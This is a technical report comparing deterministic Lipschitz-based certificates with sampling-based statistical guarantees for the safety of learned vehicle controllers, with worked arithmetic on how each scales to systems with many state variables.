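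A deterministic proof needs more care because one wrong comparison invalidates it. Rounding every intermediate bound in the unfavourable direction keeps the result valid. An iterative solver for the cone programs stops near the minimum, and its value may be slightly above the true minimum, which makes a ball look safer than it is. The dual problem gives a value that is never above the minimum, so the engineer should use that value instead (author's own derivation).

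Even a reference solution has numerical error. The grid solution's evader should never lose from a state with a positive value, yet it lost 10% of the runs in the table above. All the runs started close to the boundary, where small errors in the grid values or their slopes are most likely to matter.

### Knowing where the vehicle is

All of these guarantees assume a known starting state, but a vehicle only has an estimate of it. If a ball of radius $r$ around the estimate is certified, the guarantee holds for estimation errors of up to $r$, and the controls recorded for that ball work without further measurements.

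A list of balls certified in advance gives less protection. Each ball has its own recorded controls, so the vehicle must identify which ball contains its true state. With $r=0.1$ and an estimation error of up to 0.03, the true state is certain to be in a ball only if the estimate is within 0.07 of its centre. In 12 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.07 has 1.4% of the volume of the original (author's own arithmetic). Certifying a new ball around each estimate during the flight avoids this loss.

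A sampled set gives no guarantee for any particular neighbourhood. Even when a vehicle's estimated state is inside the set, its true state may be just outside, or among the small share that fails. The rollouts also give the policy the exact state at every step, while the real policy acts on estimates. If an engineer includes the sensors and the estimator in the simulation, the violation rate covers random measurement errors of the simulated kind, but not errors that someone causes deliberately.

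Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, built a safety filter for that case. In their main example, a simulated aircraft taxis at 5 m/s on a runway that extends 10 m to either side of the centreline. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images of 8 by 16 pixels, and an attacker can change each pixel slightly. At every step the filter works as follows:

1. A network verifier bounds every estimate that the unaltered image could have produced.
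2. The filter widens this range by the estimator's own maximum error. The result is a box that contains the true state.
3. The filter checks the aircraft's intended control against every state in the box and every allowed disturbance, using a value function computed on a grid.
4. If any combination would leave the safe set, the filter replaces the control with the one that has the best worst case.

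Without the filter, the attack steered the aircraft off the runway. With it, the aircraft and all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the measurements stayed on the runway. Each step took about 0.03 seconds. For a few metres the box extended beyond the safe set, but the filter commanded a full right turn, which moved every possible state in a safe direction.

That manoeuvre works because one control is good for the whole box, and the proof assumes that such a control exists. The assumption fails for a Dubins car pointing almost straight at the disc, since some of the states in its box require a left turn and others a right turn. The theory also covers only a single control input and assumes that the estimator's maximum error is known. Rober and colleagues propose to determine and verify a bound on this error in a calibration after training, but if the calibration uses a finite set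 of test images, the bound has the same weakness as a Lipschitz constant estimated from samples.

The table lists what each method needs.

| Assumption | Certified ball | Sampled set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Correct, or wrong by no more than the allowed disturbance | Simulator matches the vehicle; may be a black box |
| Lipschitz constants | True upper bounds wherever trajectories can go | Not needed |
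| Disturbances | Never larger than $d_{\max}$ | Absent, or of the kind simulated |
| Sampling | Not needed | Independent draws from a stated distribution |
| Time steps | Simulation error and gaps between steps bounded | The same |
| Arithmetic | Every bound rounded in the safe direction | Errors smaller than the tolerance on $J$ |
| State estimate | Possible true states all inside one ball | Exact, or with the estimator's errors simulated |

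## Which method reaches higher dimensions?

Sampling reaches higher dimensions when the goal is to certify a whole region, because the number of simulations it needs doesn't depend on the number of state variables. Lipschitz methods have to fill the region with certified balls, and the number of balls needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables. But certifying only the neighbourhood of a vehicle's current state takes one ball, and Lipschitz certificates have done this with 12 state variables.

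### A sample size without a dimension

Lin and Bansal used 75,683 rollouts per round for the car with three state variables, the rocket with six and the three-car system with nine. The same number would be enough for a system with forty, because the test records only whether each rollout succeeds, and the binomial argument depends only on the share of the set that fails. Similarly, a random sample of 1,000 voters has practically the same margin of error in a city as in a large country.

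In the general scenario formula, $d$ is the number of unknowns, not the dimension of the state, and a single correction level is one unknown. For the 12-variable drone race, *From Global to Local* used 158 samples, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$. Setting $d=12$ by mistake would give 379. A correction with more unknowns would need more samples. For example, a level that varies linearly across the state space has $n+1$ unknowns for $n$ state variables, which would raise the number of samples for the three cars from 75,683 to 93,683 (author's own arithmetic).

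The guarantee does permit wider unsafe regions as the dimension grows, though. Suppose the safe set is an $n$-dimensional cube and all its unsafe states form a smaller cube inside it. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$, the small cube's side can be up to $0.001^{1/n}$ of the large one's, which is 10% in three dimensions, 46% in nine and 56% in twelve. To rule out unsafe cubes wider than 10% in twelve dimensions, $\varepsilon$ would have to be $10^{-12}$, and a test with no violations at $\beta=10^{-16}$ would need about $3.7\times10^{13}$ rollouts (author's own arithmetic). The sample size is therefore independent of the dimension only when the permitted share of the volume is fixed, and it also grows exponentially if the permitted width is fixed instead.

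### Copies of the same system

The earlier one-variable system, $\dot x = x+u$ with $|u|\le1$ and a one-second horizon, can be extended to $n$ dimensions to show at what dimension one method starts to need less computation than the other. The extended system consists of $n$ independent copies, each with its own control and a starting state between 0 and 2. It fails if any copy reaches 2, so the safe set is the cube in which every coordinate is below 1.368.

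The Lipschitz method divides each axis into 100 cells as before, which makes $100^n$ small cubes. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, the drift still grows by a factor of $e$, and a cube passes when every coordinate of its centre passes. The sampling method needs the same number of rollouts for every $n$ (author's own arithmetic):

| Copies $n$ | Cells to simulate | Sampled rollouts per round | Share of the safe set that the cells certify |
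| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 75,683 | 99.4% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 75,683 | 98.9% |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 75,683 | 98.3% |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 75,683 | 96.6% |
| 9 | $10^{18}$ | 75,683 | 94.9% |
| 12 | $10^{24}$ | 75,683 | 93.3% |

The Lipschitz method takes less computation than the sampling method for one or two copies, but more for three or more. This holds even when the sampling loop runs for four rounds, which takes about 303,000 rollouts. With $\varepsilon=10^{-4}$, four rounds take about three million rollouts, so the Lipschitz method still takes less computation for three copies, but more for four.

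Coarser cells also move the crossing point. With ten cells per axis, the Lipschitz method takes less computation for up to four copies, since $10^4$ is below 75,683. But it certifies each coordinate only up to 1.2, so with four copies it certifies 59% of the safe set (author's own arithmetic).

An engineer who notices that the copies don't interact can certify each one separately. This takes $100n$ simulations instead of an exponentially growing number, and gives exactly the same certified set. Givens and colleagues note that exact grid solvers can also go beyond a few variables, but only if the dynamics decompose into self-contained subsystems.

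### One ball and a whole region

The polynomial complexity that Li and colleagues state is for computing one certificate. If the dynamics are a matrix multiplication, a step with 12 variables takes 16 times as many multiplications as a step with three.

The drift bound need not get worse in higher dimensions either. For an object that moves along a line and is controlled through its acceleration, with time steps of 0.1 s, $L_x$ is 1.051. Six such objects together have 12 state variables, but $L_x$ is still 1.051 because none of them affects the others' motion (author's own arithmetic).

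The cost of certifying a region is the cost of one certificate multiplied by the number of balls. The balls must together have at least the volume of the region, so covering the cube $[-1,1]^n$ with balls of radius $r$ takes at least

$$\frac{2^n}{b_n r^n}$$

of them, where $b_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions. For $n=12$, $b_n=\pi^6/720\approx1.34$. The table uses the paper's radius of 0.1 and its rate of ten certificates per second (author's own arithmetic):

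| State variables | Balls needed, at least | Time at ten per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 128 | 13 seconds |
| 3 | 1,910 | 3 minutes |
| 6 | $1.2\times10^{7}$ | 14 days |
| 9 | $1.6\times10^{11}$ | 490 years |
| 12 | $3.1\times10^{15}$ | 10 million years |

These are lower bounds because balls can't fill a cube without overlapping. Placing the centres on a square grid takes about $3.4\times10^{18}$ balls in 12 dimensions, a thousand times the lower bound.

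Faster hardware speeds up the checks, but not enough to make 12 dimensions practical. *From Global to Local* checks 468 states in one batch on a desktop GPU, with 30 steps each, in 77 milliseconds on average. At that rate, about 6,000 states per second, checking the minimum number of balls for 12 dimensions would still take 16,000 years. Doubling the radius would divide the number of balls by 4,096, but a larger ball is harder to certify (this report's own arithmetic).

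The 12-variable drone study therefore did not certify the whole state space. Li and colleagues describe two ways to use local certificates instead. Online, the drone certifies a ball around its current state, which requires one certificate at a time regardless of the size of the state space. Offline, an engineer certifies enough balls to cover a chosen region, such as the area near the gate. This is practical if most of the variables are nearly fixed. For example, if only the overtaking drone's horizontal position varies, within a 2 m by 2 m area, 225 balls are enough and take about 23 seconds to certify (author's own arithmetic).

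The volumes in the study come from a third procedure. Li and colleagues drew 10,000 random states and counted how many had a positive certificate. This estimates how large the certified set would be if someone tested every state. The 10,000 balls themselves would fill only about three trillionths of the cube $[-1,1]^{12}$ (author's own arithmetic). The estimate doesn't provide a list of certified states, so a vehicle that starts somewhere new has to run the certificate there.

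*From Global to Local* restricts its grid in the same way. The 468 states form an 18 by 26 grid over the ego drone's horizontal position, with the opponent's current state held fixed, and the program recomputes the grid as the opponent moves. The paper suggests that, given enough memory, one could compute the certificate for all 12 variables in advance and look it up in flight. With 20 points per axis, the lookup table would have $4\times10^{15}$ entries. At one bit each, it would fill 512 terabytes, and the same GPU would need about 21,000 years to compute it (author's own arithmetic).

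When the state estimate is off by the same amount in every coordinate, a ball of fixed radius allows less error in each as the number of coordinates grows. A ball of radius 0.1 allows an error of only 0.029 per coordinate with 12 coordinates, and 0.016 with 40 (author's own arithmetic).

### What the sampling formula leaves out

The formula counts only the rollouts, not the states that the program draws and discards because they lie outside the candidate set. In the copies example, the safe set fills $0.684^n$ of the domain. With nine copies, the program draws about 31 states for each one it keeps. With 40 copies, it draws about four million for each one it keeps, so one round of 75,683 samples requires $3\times10^{11}$ network evaluations, which would take over eight hours at an assumed ten million evaluations per second (author's own arithmetic).

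Published avoidance problems have needed few draws per sample, because most of the space is far from any obstacle. In Givens and colleagues' problems with 9 and 13 variables, the states outside the shifted tube make up more than half of the domain for every network, so each sample takes fewer than two draws on average. The number of draws is more likely to be a problem when a vehicle has to reach a small target, because the useful starting states can then be a tiny part of the domain.

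Rollout time also grows with the horizon, but only linearly, while the drift bound grows exponentially. Running 100 steps from each of 75,683 states requires 7.6 million policy evaluations. At the GPU rate above, 30-step rollouts from the same states would take about 12 seconds (author's own arithmetic), which is negligible next to the hours of training.

The main difficulty in higher dimensions is learning the value function. Givens and colleagues tested two versions of the same game between two aircraft, one with three variables for the relative position and heading and the other with six for the absolute positions and headings. They used the same network size, training length and number of sampled points per iteration for both, which makes the comparison unusually clean.

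| | 3 variables | 6 variables |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepReach: overlap with the true tube | 0.939 | 0.950 |
| DeepReach: excess volume of the shifted tube | 34% | 75% |
| ConDR: excess volume of the shifted tube | 12% | 28% |

The overlap is the volume that the learned and true tubes share, divided by the volume that they cover together. The excess, calculated here from the published volumes, is how much larger the shifted tube is than the true tube. DeepReach's overlap didn't get worse with six variables, but its sampled residual bound, which sets the size of the shift, tripled, and the excess volume more than doubled.

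The same correction also removes a larger share of the safe set in higher dimensions, even if the network is no less accurate. In the copies example, raising the level from 0 to 0.1 moves the boundary inwards by 0.037 along every axis. This removes 2.7% of the safe set for one copy, 22% for nine and 66% for 40 (author's own arithmetic). This effect could explain part of the 26% loss in Lin and Bansal's nine-variable problem, although its three cars have only three pairwise boundaries rather than nine.

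Training also takes more epochs as the number of variables grows. Givens and colleagues trained for 15,000 epochs on the games with three and six variables, 60,000 on the nine-variable problem and 104,000 on a 13-variable quadrotor. DeepReach still produced a weak safety filter for the quadrotor, which hit the obstacle in 8.5% of runs without a filter and 8.1% with DeepReach's. ConDR's filter lowered this to 5.2%. Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, since nobody could check whether the starting states were safe.

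### Systems with up to 40 variables

According to Givens and colleagues, the residual alone can be too weak a training signal for high-dimensional systems. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* adds direct estimates of the value. *Model predictive control* (MPC) simulates many control sequences from a state and picks the best of them. In an avoidance problem without a disturbance, the smallest $l$ along the resulting trajectory, like a rollout cost, can't exceed $V$, apart from simulation error. The search doesn't require a grid over the state space.

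*Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026), which calls the resulting solver state-of-the-art, describes its training in three phases:

1. The network learns to reproduce the MPC estimates.
2. It trains on the estimates and the residual together, while the range of times expands backwards from $T$. The program periodically recomputes the estimates with the help of the current network.
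3. A final phase penalises false claims of safety more heavily.

The method's last step applies a conformal prediction correction with $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ and $\beta=10^{-16}$. The test systems were a drone that moves only vertically (two state variables and one variable parameter), a small racing car (seven state variables), a quadrotor (13 state variables) and a "publisher–subscriber" system (40 state variables). The paper does not state the number of verification rollouts, but a test without failures needs 36,823 rollouts at these settings.

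The recovered volumes can't be compared across these systems because the paper gives them as a share of the true tube for the 40-variable system and as a share of the state space for the others. A recovered volume of 50% would mean that half of the true tube is missing for the 40-variable system, but it could be the whole tube for the others.

The true tube in 40 dimensions is available only if the system has a special structure, presumably one that splits it into small subsystems. Without such structure, even a grid with two points per axis would have $2^{40}$ points, about a trillion, and would still be far too coarse. The system is therefore a good test of whether a network can handle 40 inputs, but it provides weaker evidence about a machine whose 40 variables all affect each other.

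Volume is also a coarse measure of success, since a learned tube that is too large on one side and too small on the other can have the right volume. In *Contract2Reach*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a different solver on the vertical drone, the quadrotor and the 40-variable system. For the vertical drone and the 40-variable system, they also measured errors along the boundary and found some that volume-based measures can miss.

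Their method divides the horizon into time slices and trains one network per slice, working backwards from $T$. Let $\Delta_1$ be the time between slices and $\Delta_2$ the length of a short simulated step within a slice. At each state, the new value is the smaller of $l$ and a weighted average,

$$(1-\kappa)\,V_{\text{next slice}}(x) \;+\; \kappa\,\max_u V_{\text{this slice}}\big(x+f(x,u)\,\Delta_2\big), \qquad \kappa=\frac{\Delta_1}{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}.$$

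The next slice's network is already trained, so only the second term is unknown. Each exact update multiplies the largest error within the slice by at most $\kappa$. Because $\kappa$ is below 1, every slice has a unique solution without needing the discount factor that Li and colleagues use. If the two steps are equal, each update at least halves the error. Lee and colleagues prove that the exact scheme converges to the true value function as both steps shrink to zero.

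The networks still have approximation errors. Uniform samples rarely land near the boundary in high dimensions, so the program searches for it by bisecting between states that the network classifies as safe and unsafe. It also lowers the training value whenever a simulated trajectory gives a lower one. These steps should reduce optimistic errors, but certifying the result would still require a test on new samples.

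### Comparing the results

Deterministic results exist for smaller regions or for smaller systems, partly because proof solvers limit the size of the network.

| Work | Largest system | State variables | What the evidence covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPC-guided DeepReach | Publisher–subscriber | 40 | All but a share $10^{-3}$ of the corrected set |
| Givens and colleagues | Quadrotor | 13 | Residual on 99% of the domain; no formal certificate |
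| *From Global to Local* | Drone race | 12 | Sampled states, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ |
| Lin and Bansal | Three cars | 9 | All but a share $10^{-3}$ of the corrected set |
| Li and colleagues | Drone race | 12 | Every state in each ball that passes |
| Yang and colleagues | Robot arm | 6 | Every state in the verified set |
| CARe | Double integrator | 2 | Every state in the domain |

Sampling leads by 40 variables to 12, but this doesn't rank the methods, because no two rows certify the same kind of set for the same system. Li and colleagues' drone has to reach a target despite an uncertain opponent, while the quadrotor only has to avoid a cylinder and faces no disturbance. The quadrotor's count of 13 variables also slightly overstates its dimension, because four of them describe its orientation as a quaternion of length 1, and any three of those determine the fourth up to its sign.

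The structure of the dynamics can matter far more than the number of variables. Lin and Bansal cite a 2019 paper by Bak, Tran and Johnson on numerical verification of affine systems, whose equations are linear apart from a constant, with up to a billion dimensions. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same system and region, with the same disturbance, and report the volume each certifies in a fixed computing time. The two 12-variable drone races come closest to this. *From Global to Local* takes its race from Li and colleagues, but it drops the disturbance and does not compare the certified volumes.

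## Can samples give a worst-case guarantee?

Samples can rule out every unsafe state in the interior of a set if the value function $V$ has a known Lipschitz constant. A ball of nearly unsafe states then surrounds any unsafe state, and a large enough sample will almost certainly include a point in that ball. However, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

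### Every unsafe state has bad neighbours

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $V$ follows from the vehicle model, because two cars that start close together and apply the same controls have nearly the same clearance. For the Dubins car with a one-second horizon, $L$ is about 1.17 with position in metres and heading in radians (author's calculation).

For a system without disturbances, the argument goes as follows:

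1. Choose a margin $\gamma > 0$ (unrelated to the discount factor of the same name). Draw $N$ states from a fixed set $S$, simulate the induced policy from each one, and count a sample as failed if $J_{\tilde\pi} \le \gamma$, instead of $J_{\tilde\pi}\le 0$.
2. The binomial condition turns this count into an $\varepsilon$. With confidence $1-\beta$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ of $S$ has $J_{\tilde\pi}\le\gamma$. Since $J_{\tilde\pi}$ never exceeds $V$, at most a share $\varepsilon$ has $V\le\gamma$.
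3. Suppose that some state $x$ in $S$ has $V(x)\le 0$. Then every state within $r = \gamma/L$ of $x$ has $V\le\gamma$.
4. If this ball lies inside $S$ and makes up more than a share $\varepsilon$ of it, steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. So no such $x$ exists.

In one dimension, the argument can lose very little of the safe set, as the earlier system $\dot x = x+u$ shows. There $L = e$, the true boundary is 1.368, and the network wrongly accepts a pocket of width $10^{-5}$ at 1.8. Suppose that 36,823 samples contain no failure, so that $\varepsilon = 10^{-3}$ at $\beta = 10^{-16}$. A ball of radius 0.0007 has probability greater than $\varepsilon$, and the margin is $\gamma\approx0.0019$. The argument certifies every start between 0.0007 and 1.3665, which is 99.8% of the safe set. It also excludes the pocket, even though no sample landed there, because the pocket is too narrow to contain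 a ball of that radius (author's own arithmetic).

The result no longer includes the violation rate $\varepsilon$, but it still includes the confidence parameter $\beta$. With probability up to $\beta$, the sample is misleading and the certified region may contain unsafe states.

The argument also doesn't cover states near the edge of $S$, because part of the ball around them lies outside $S$. At a flat edge half of the ball is missing, and at the corner of an $n$-dimensional box only $1/2^n$ of it remains. An engineer can either certify only the states at least $r$ from the edge or lower $\varepsilon$ to match the smaller piece, which for a corner in nine dimensions means dividing it by 512. Checking that a ball fits inside $S$ is easier when $S$ is a box than when it contains the states with $\tilde V>\delta$, which requires a bound on the network's slopes, and the available bounds are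 usually far too high.

Finally, $V>0$ means that some control keeps the vehicle safe, but the induced policy may not choose it. The policy can switch abruptly between neighbouring states, so $J_{\tilde\pi}$ need not have a finite Lipschitz constant, and the test can miss a thin strip of states where the policy steers badly. A vehicle at $x$ can still find safe controls, because some state in the ball around $x$ has $J_{\tilde\pi}>\gamma$, and replaying the controls from that state's rollout also keeps the vehicle at $x$ safe. If the ball makes up a share $p$ of $S$, a state drawn at random from the ball supplies such controls with probability at least $1-\varepsilon/p$ (author's own derivation).

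### The margin in higher dimensions

Suppose $S$ is the cube $[-1,1]^n$ and the samples are uniform. A ball of radius $r$ fills a fraction $b_n(r/2)^n$ of the cube, where $b_n$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. In high dimensions this fraction is tiny unless the radius is large. The table, calculated for this report, uses $\beta=10^{-16}$ and assumes no failures.

| State variables | Radius needed at $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ | Share of the cube at least that far from its edge | Samples for a radius of 0.1 |
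| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.036 | 93% | 4,673 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 67% | $7\times10^4$ |
| 6 | 0.48 | 2% | $5\times10^8$ |
| 9 | 0.81 | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $6\times10^{12}$ |
| 12 | 1.10 | none | $1\times10^{17}$ |

With three variables, the result is usable but conservative. For the Dubins car, a radius of 0.12 requires a margin of about 0.145 m. A car pointing straight at the disc has that much predicted clearance only from 0.77 m outwards. The certified interior starts 0.12 m beyond that, at 0.89 m, while the true boundary is at 0.58 m.

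With nine variables, no states are left. In the three-car problem, with positions and headings between −1 and 1 and a one-second horizon, the margin would be 1.34 m, so the cars would have to stay 1.59 m apart. But in every state at least 0.81 from the edge of the cube, the cars are within 0.53 m of each other. More simulations help slowly, since ten times as many samples reduce the radius by 54% in three dimensions but only 23% in nine (author's own arithmetic).

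Choosing the test states more cleverly can't remove the exponential growth if only the Lipschitz constant is known. Suppose every tested state has $V=\gamma$ and some untested state is at least $\gamma/L$ from all of them. A function that equals $\gamma$ except for a cone-shaped dip to zero at the untested state agrees with every test and has Lipschitz constant $L$. The tests therefore can't exclude an unsafe state unless the balls of radius $\gamma/L$ around the tested states cover the region (author's own derivation). Random sampling needs about 37 times the volume-based minimum number of balls at this $\beta$, but the number grows exponentially on a grid too, because the worst-case claim requires covering the region.

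### Where the result comes from

The conversion from a violation rate to a worst-case margin comes from *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* by Mohajerin Esfahani, Sutter and Lygeros (2013). They credit the underlying idea to a 2012 paper by Kanamori and Takeda and extend it to more general kinds of uncertainty.

Their setting is an optimization problem whose constraint must hold for every value of an uncertain quantity, which in reachability is the starting state. Suppose that the constraint function has Lipschitz constant $L$ in that quantity and that every ball of radius $r$ has probability at least $g(r)$. If a solution violates the constraint in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of cases, the worst violation is at most

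$$L\,g^{-1}(\varepsilon).$$

Here $g^{-1}(\varepsilon)$ is the radius at which a ball is sure to hold a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability. With $n$ uncertain variables, $g(r)$ shrinks like $r^n$, so the number of samples needed for a given precision grows exponentially with $n$. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues say this growth appears inherent in using scenario programs for worst-case bounds.

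They also show why the margin is necessary. Suppose the task is to find the largest number that doesn't exceed any value in an interval starting at zero. The correct answer is zero, but a scenario program returns the smallest sampled value. If the sampling distribution has no point masses, that value is positive with probability one, and therefore too large, however many samples the program uses. Lin and Bansal's estimate $\hat\delta$ has a similar bias.

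One example in the paper, a filter that detects a cyber intrusion in a power network despite unknown changes in load, avoids the exponential growth in the number of samples. Each load change is a four-second curve made of 31 cosine terms, but a single number between 0 and 1 determines all 31 coefficients, so the uncertainty is one-dimensional and $g(r)$ is proportional to $r$. At $\beta = 0.01$, 22,618 samples are enough for a worst-case margin of 0.0005, although the filter has 55 coefficients to optimise. A vehicle with nine state variables could also avoid this growth if its possible starting states differed in only one or two respects.

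### Barrier certificates

Researchers have used the same conversion mostly for *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ of the state that is zero or negative at every allowed start, positive at every unsafe state, and nonincreasing along every trajectory. So a vehicle that starts with $B\le0$ never reaches an unsafe state. These conditions must hold at infinitely many states, so sampling them raises the same question as sampling rollouts.

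Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) survey this work in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* and state the result for both random samples and a grid. Both versions solve the sampled problem, then check whether the conditions hold with enough margin to cover the gaps between samples. With independent random samples, this removes the violation rate from the guarantee but leaves the confidence parameter. A grid also removes the confidence parameter if the system is deterministic. They consider both versions mainly suited to simulators, because each needs many separate runs from prescribed states.

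*Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) gives the permitted violation rate as $(m/L)^n$, for a margin $m$, Lipschitz constant $L$ and $n$ state variables. With $m/L = 0.1$, the rate is $10^{-3}$ for three variables and $10^{-9}$ for nine. A quadratic certificate has 6 coefficients in three variables and 45 in nine. If these are the only unknowns, Campi and colleagues' formula requires about 86,000 samples for three variables and $1.6\times10^{11}$ for nine, at $\beta=10^{-16}$ (this report's own arithmetic). These systems are also random, so each sampled state needs repeated simulations to estimate an average.

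The Lipschitz constant causes a further difficulty because it is a property of the certificate's conditions and so depends on the certificate. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) notes that, for quadratic certificates, computing the constant requires the certificate's coefficients, which themselves can't be computed without the constant. The paper also suggests estimating the constant from data by fitting an extreme-value distribution to observed slopes, but any estimate from samples can be too low.

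Neural certificates add another problem, because the scenario theorem needs constraints that are convex in the unknowns and a network's output is not convex in its weights. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) avoids this by training the network first and then re-optimising some of its parameters in a linear scenario program. The paper presents the sampled version as a way to handle high-dimensional systems while accepting a small chance of violation. Its bound on the probability of success holds only if the conditions are also satisfied in the small region that the scenario program leaves unverified. A known Lipschitz constant and a sufficient margin could ensure the conditions hold there too, but this would require exponentially many samples.

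Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, fix the network before testing it, so the test has no unknowns left to optimise. They reduce the number of samples by spacing them further apart deep inside the safe set. Write $f(x)$ for the next state under the learned controller, and suppose that every sampled state satisfies

$$B(f(x)) \le (1-\alpha)B(x) - m,$$

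where $\alpha$ is a decay rate between 0 and 1. If $B(x)$ is far below zero, the next value is also well below zero, and a neighbouring state can differ a great deal before its next value becomes positive. To prove that trajectories never leave the set, a sample only has to cover a radius of

$$r \le \frac{m+(1-\alpha)\,|B(x)|}{L_B L_f},$$

where $L_B$ and $L_f$ are the Lipschitz constants of $B$ and $f$. (Mulagaleti and Del Prete divide the set into layers and use the smallest $|B|$ in each.) With $m=0.01$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $L_BL_f=1.1$, the permitted radius is 0.009 at the boundary and 0.42 where $B=-0.5$.

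Layering greatly reduces the number of balls needed, but that number still grows exponentially with dimension because the states near the boundary need the finest spacing. Suppose the safe set is a ball of radius 1 and $|B|$ is the distance to its edge. In three dimensions, a uniform radius requires at least 1.3 million balls, and ideal layering lowers this to about 22,000. In nine dimensions, layering lowers the minimum from $2.4\times10^{18}$ to about $3\times10^{16}$ (author's own arithmetic).

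This method proves that the controller itself is safe, but it requires a Lipschitz constant for the vehicle and controller together. The Dubins car's optimal steering does not meet this requirement because it switches abruptly from left to right.

### When more than a Lipschitz constant is known

Samari and colleagues discuss *monotone* systems, in which trajectories that start in a certain order stay in that order. The system $\dot x=x+u$ is monotone when all trajectories receive the same controls. If a trajectory starting at 1.36 stays below 2 when the control pushes left, every trajectory that starts lower also stays below 2 under the same controls. For 12 independent copies of the system, one successful simulation from 1.36 in every coordinate therefore certifies the whole box below that point. This box covers the same 93% of the safe set for which the grid of cells needed $10^{24}$ simulations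 (author's own arithmetic).

Knowing the form of the equations can also replace most of the data. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the next state is an unknown matrix times a known list of terms, such as $x_1$, $x_1x_2$ and $\sin x_1$. A single recorded trajectory then determines the dynamics exactly if the measurements are noise-free, the list includes every term in the dynamics, and the trajectory is varied enough. With nine state variables and all linear and quadratic terms, the list has 54 entries, so 54 recorded steps could be enough by this report's own calculation.

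An SMT solver, which CARe also uses, then searches the whole state space for a violation of the certificate's conditions. Wooding and colleagues also let the certificate rise temporarily, as long as it is back down after $k$ steps, which makes a valid network easier to find. The method needs very little data, but the solver's search can still require a lot of computation as the system grows.

For a large system made of small parts, *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) builds a certificate for each subsystem with its own Lipschitz margin, and combines them if the sum of certain terms across the network is not positive. The amount of sampling needed then depends on the size of each subsystem. But the paper estimates its Lipschitz constants from data, so its margins are only as reliable as those estimates.

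### Sampling offline, certifying online

A general nine-variable system may offer none of these shortcuts. But while the vehicle is running, only its current state needs a proof. An engineer can therefore use samples offline to test the whole set $S$ and a Lipschitz certificate online to check a ball around the current state.

Suppose the vehicle starts only if this ball passes, and then replays the recorded controls. Every such start is safe in the model against every disturbance up to $d_{\max}$, whatever the violation rate. The offline test can then estimate how often the vehicle will be unable to start. The engineer runs the certificate itself on the offline samples and counts the rejections. If it rejects 5,000 of 75,683 samples, for instance, the binomial condition implies that it rejects at most 7.4% of $S$, at $\beta=10^{-16}$ (author's own arithmetic).

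A low violation rate over the whole set does not justify ignoring a rejection. The certificate accepts only states from which the recorded controls work, so all the failures are among the rejected states. If $\varepsilon=10^{-3}$ and the certificate rejects 5% of $S$, up to 2% of the rejected states may be unsafe, which is twenty times the rate for the whole set (author's own arithmetic).

If the check fails before the vehicle starts, the program can try a smaller ball, as long as the ball still covers the error in the state estimate. It can also try the tighter certificate based on cone programming, or the controls recorded from a neighbouring state. If all of these fail, the vehicle should not start, even though the state may be safe.

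During the run, the program has to check a new action before the vehicle takes it, because the old proof applies only while the vehicle follows the recorded controls. The program should predict every state the action could lead to and certify a ball that contains them all. If the ball is certified, the vehicle can take the action and adopt the new list of controls. If not, the vehicle applies the next control on the old list, which is still proved safe. In a reach-avoid problem, that list ends in the target set. In an avoid problem, it ends at the horizon, so by then the vehicle must have reached a set that it can stay in forever, such as one verified by Yang and colleagues' method (author's own derivation).

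Shorter recorded lists are easier to certify because the ball has less time to grow. Li and colleagues prove that if a faster and a slower policy are equally good under one discount factor, the faster policy scores higher under a sufficiently small discount factor. Training with a smaller discount factor should therefore favour policies that reach the target in fewer steps, although it also makes states that need many steps harder to learn.

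The published experiments test the two halves separately. Lin and Bansal correct their sets by sampling and use no online certificate, while Li and colleagues certify balls around individual states without first correcting the learned set by sampling. *From Global to Local* combines a region certified in advance with local certificates computed during a simulated drone race, but both parts give statistical guarantees, so its results don't show how often a deterministic check would reject states inside a sampled set. The combination is practical only if that rate is low enough.
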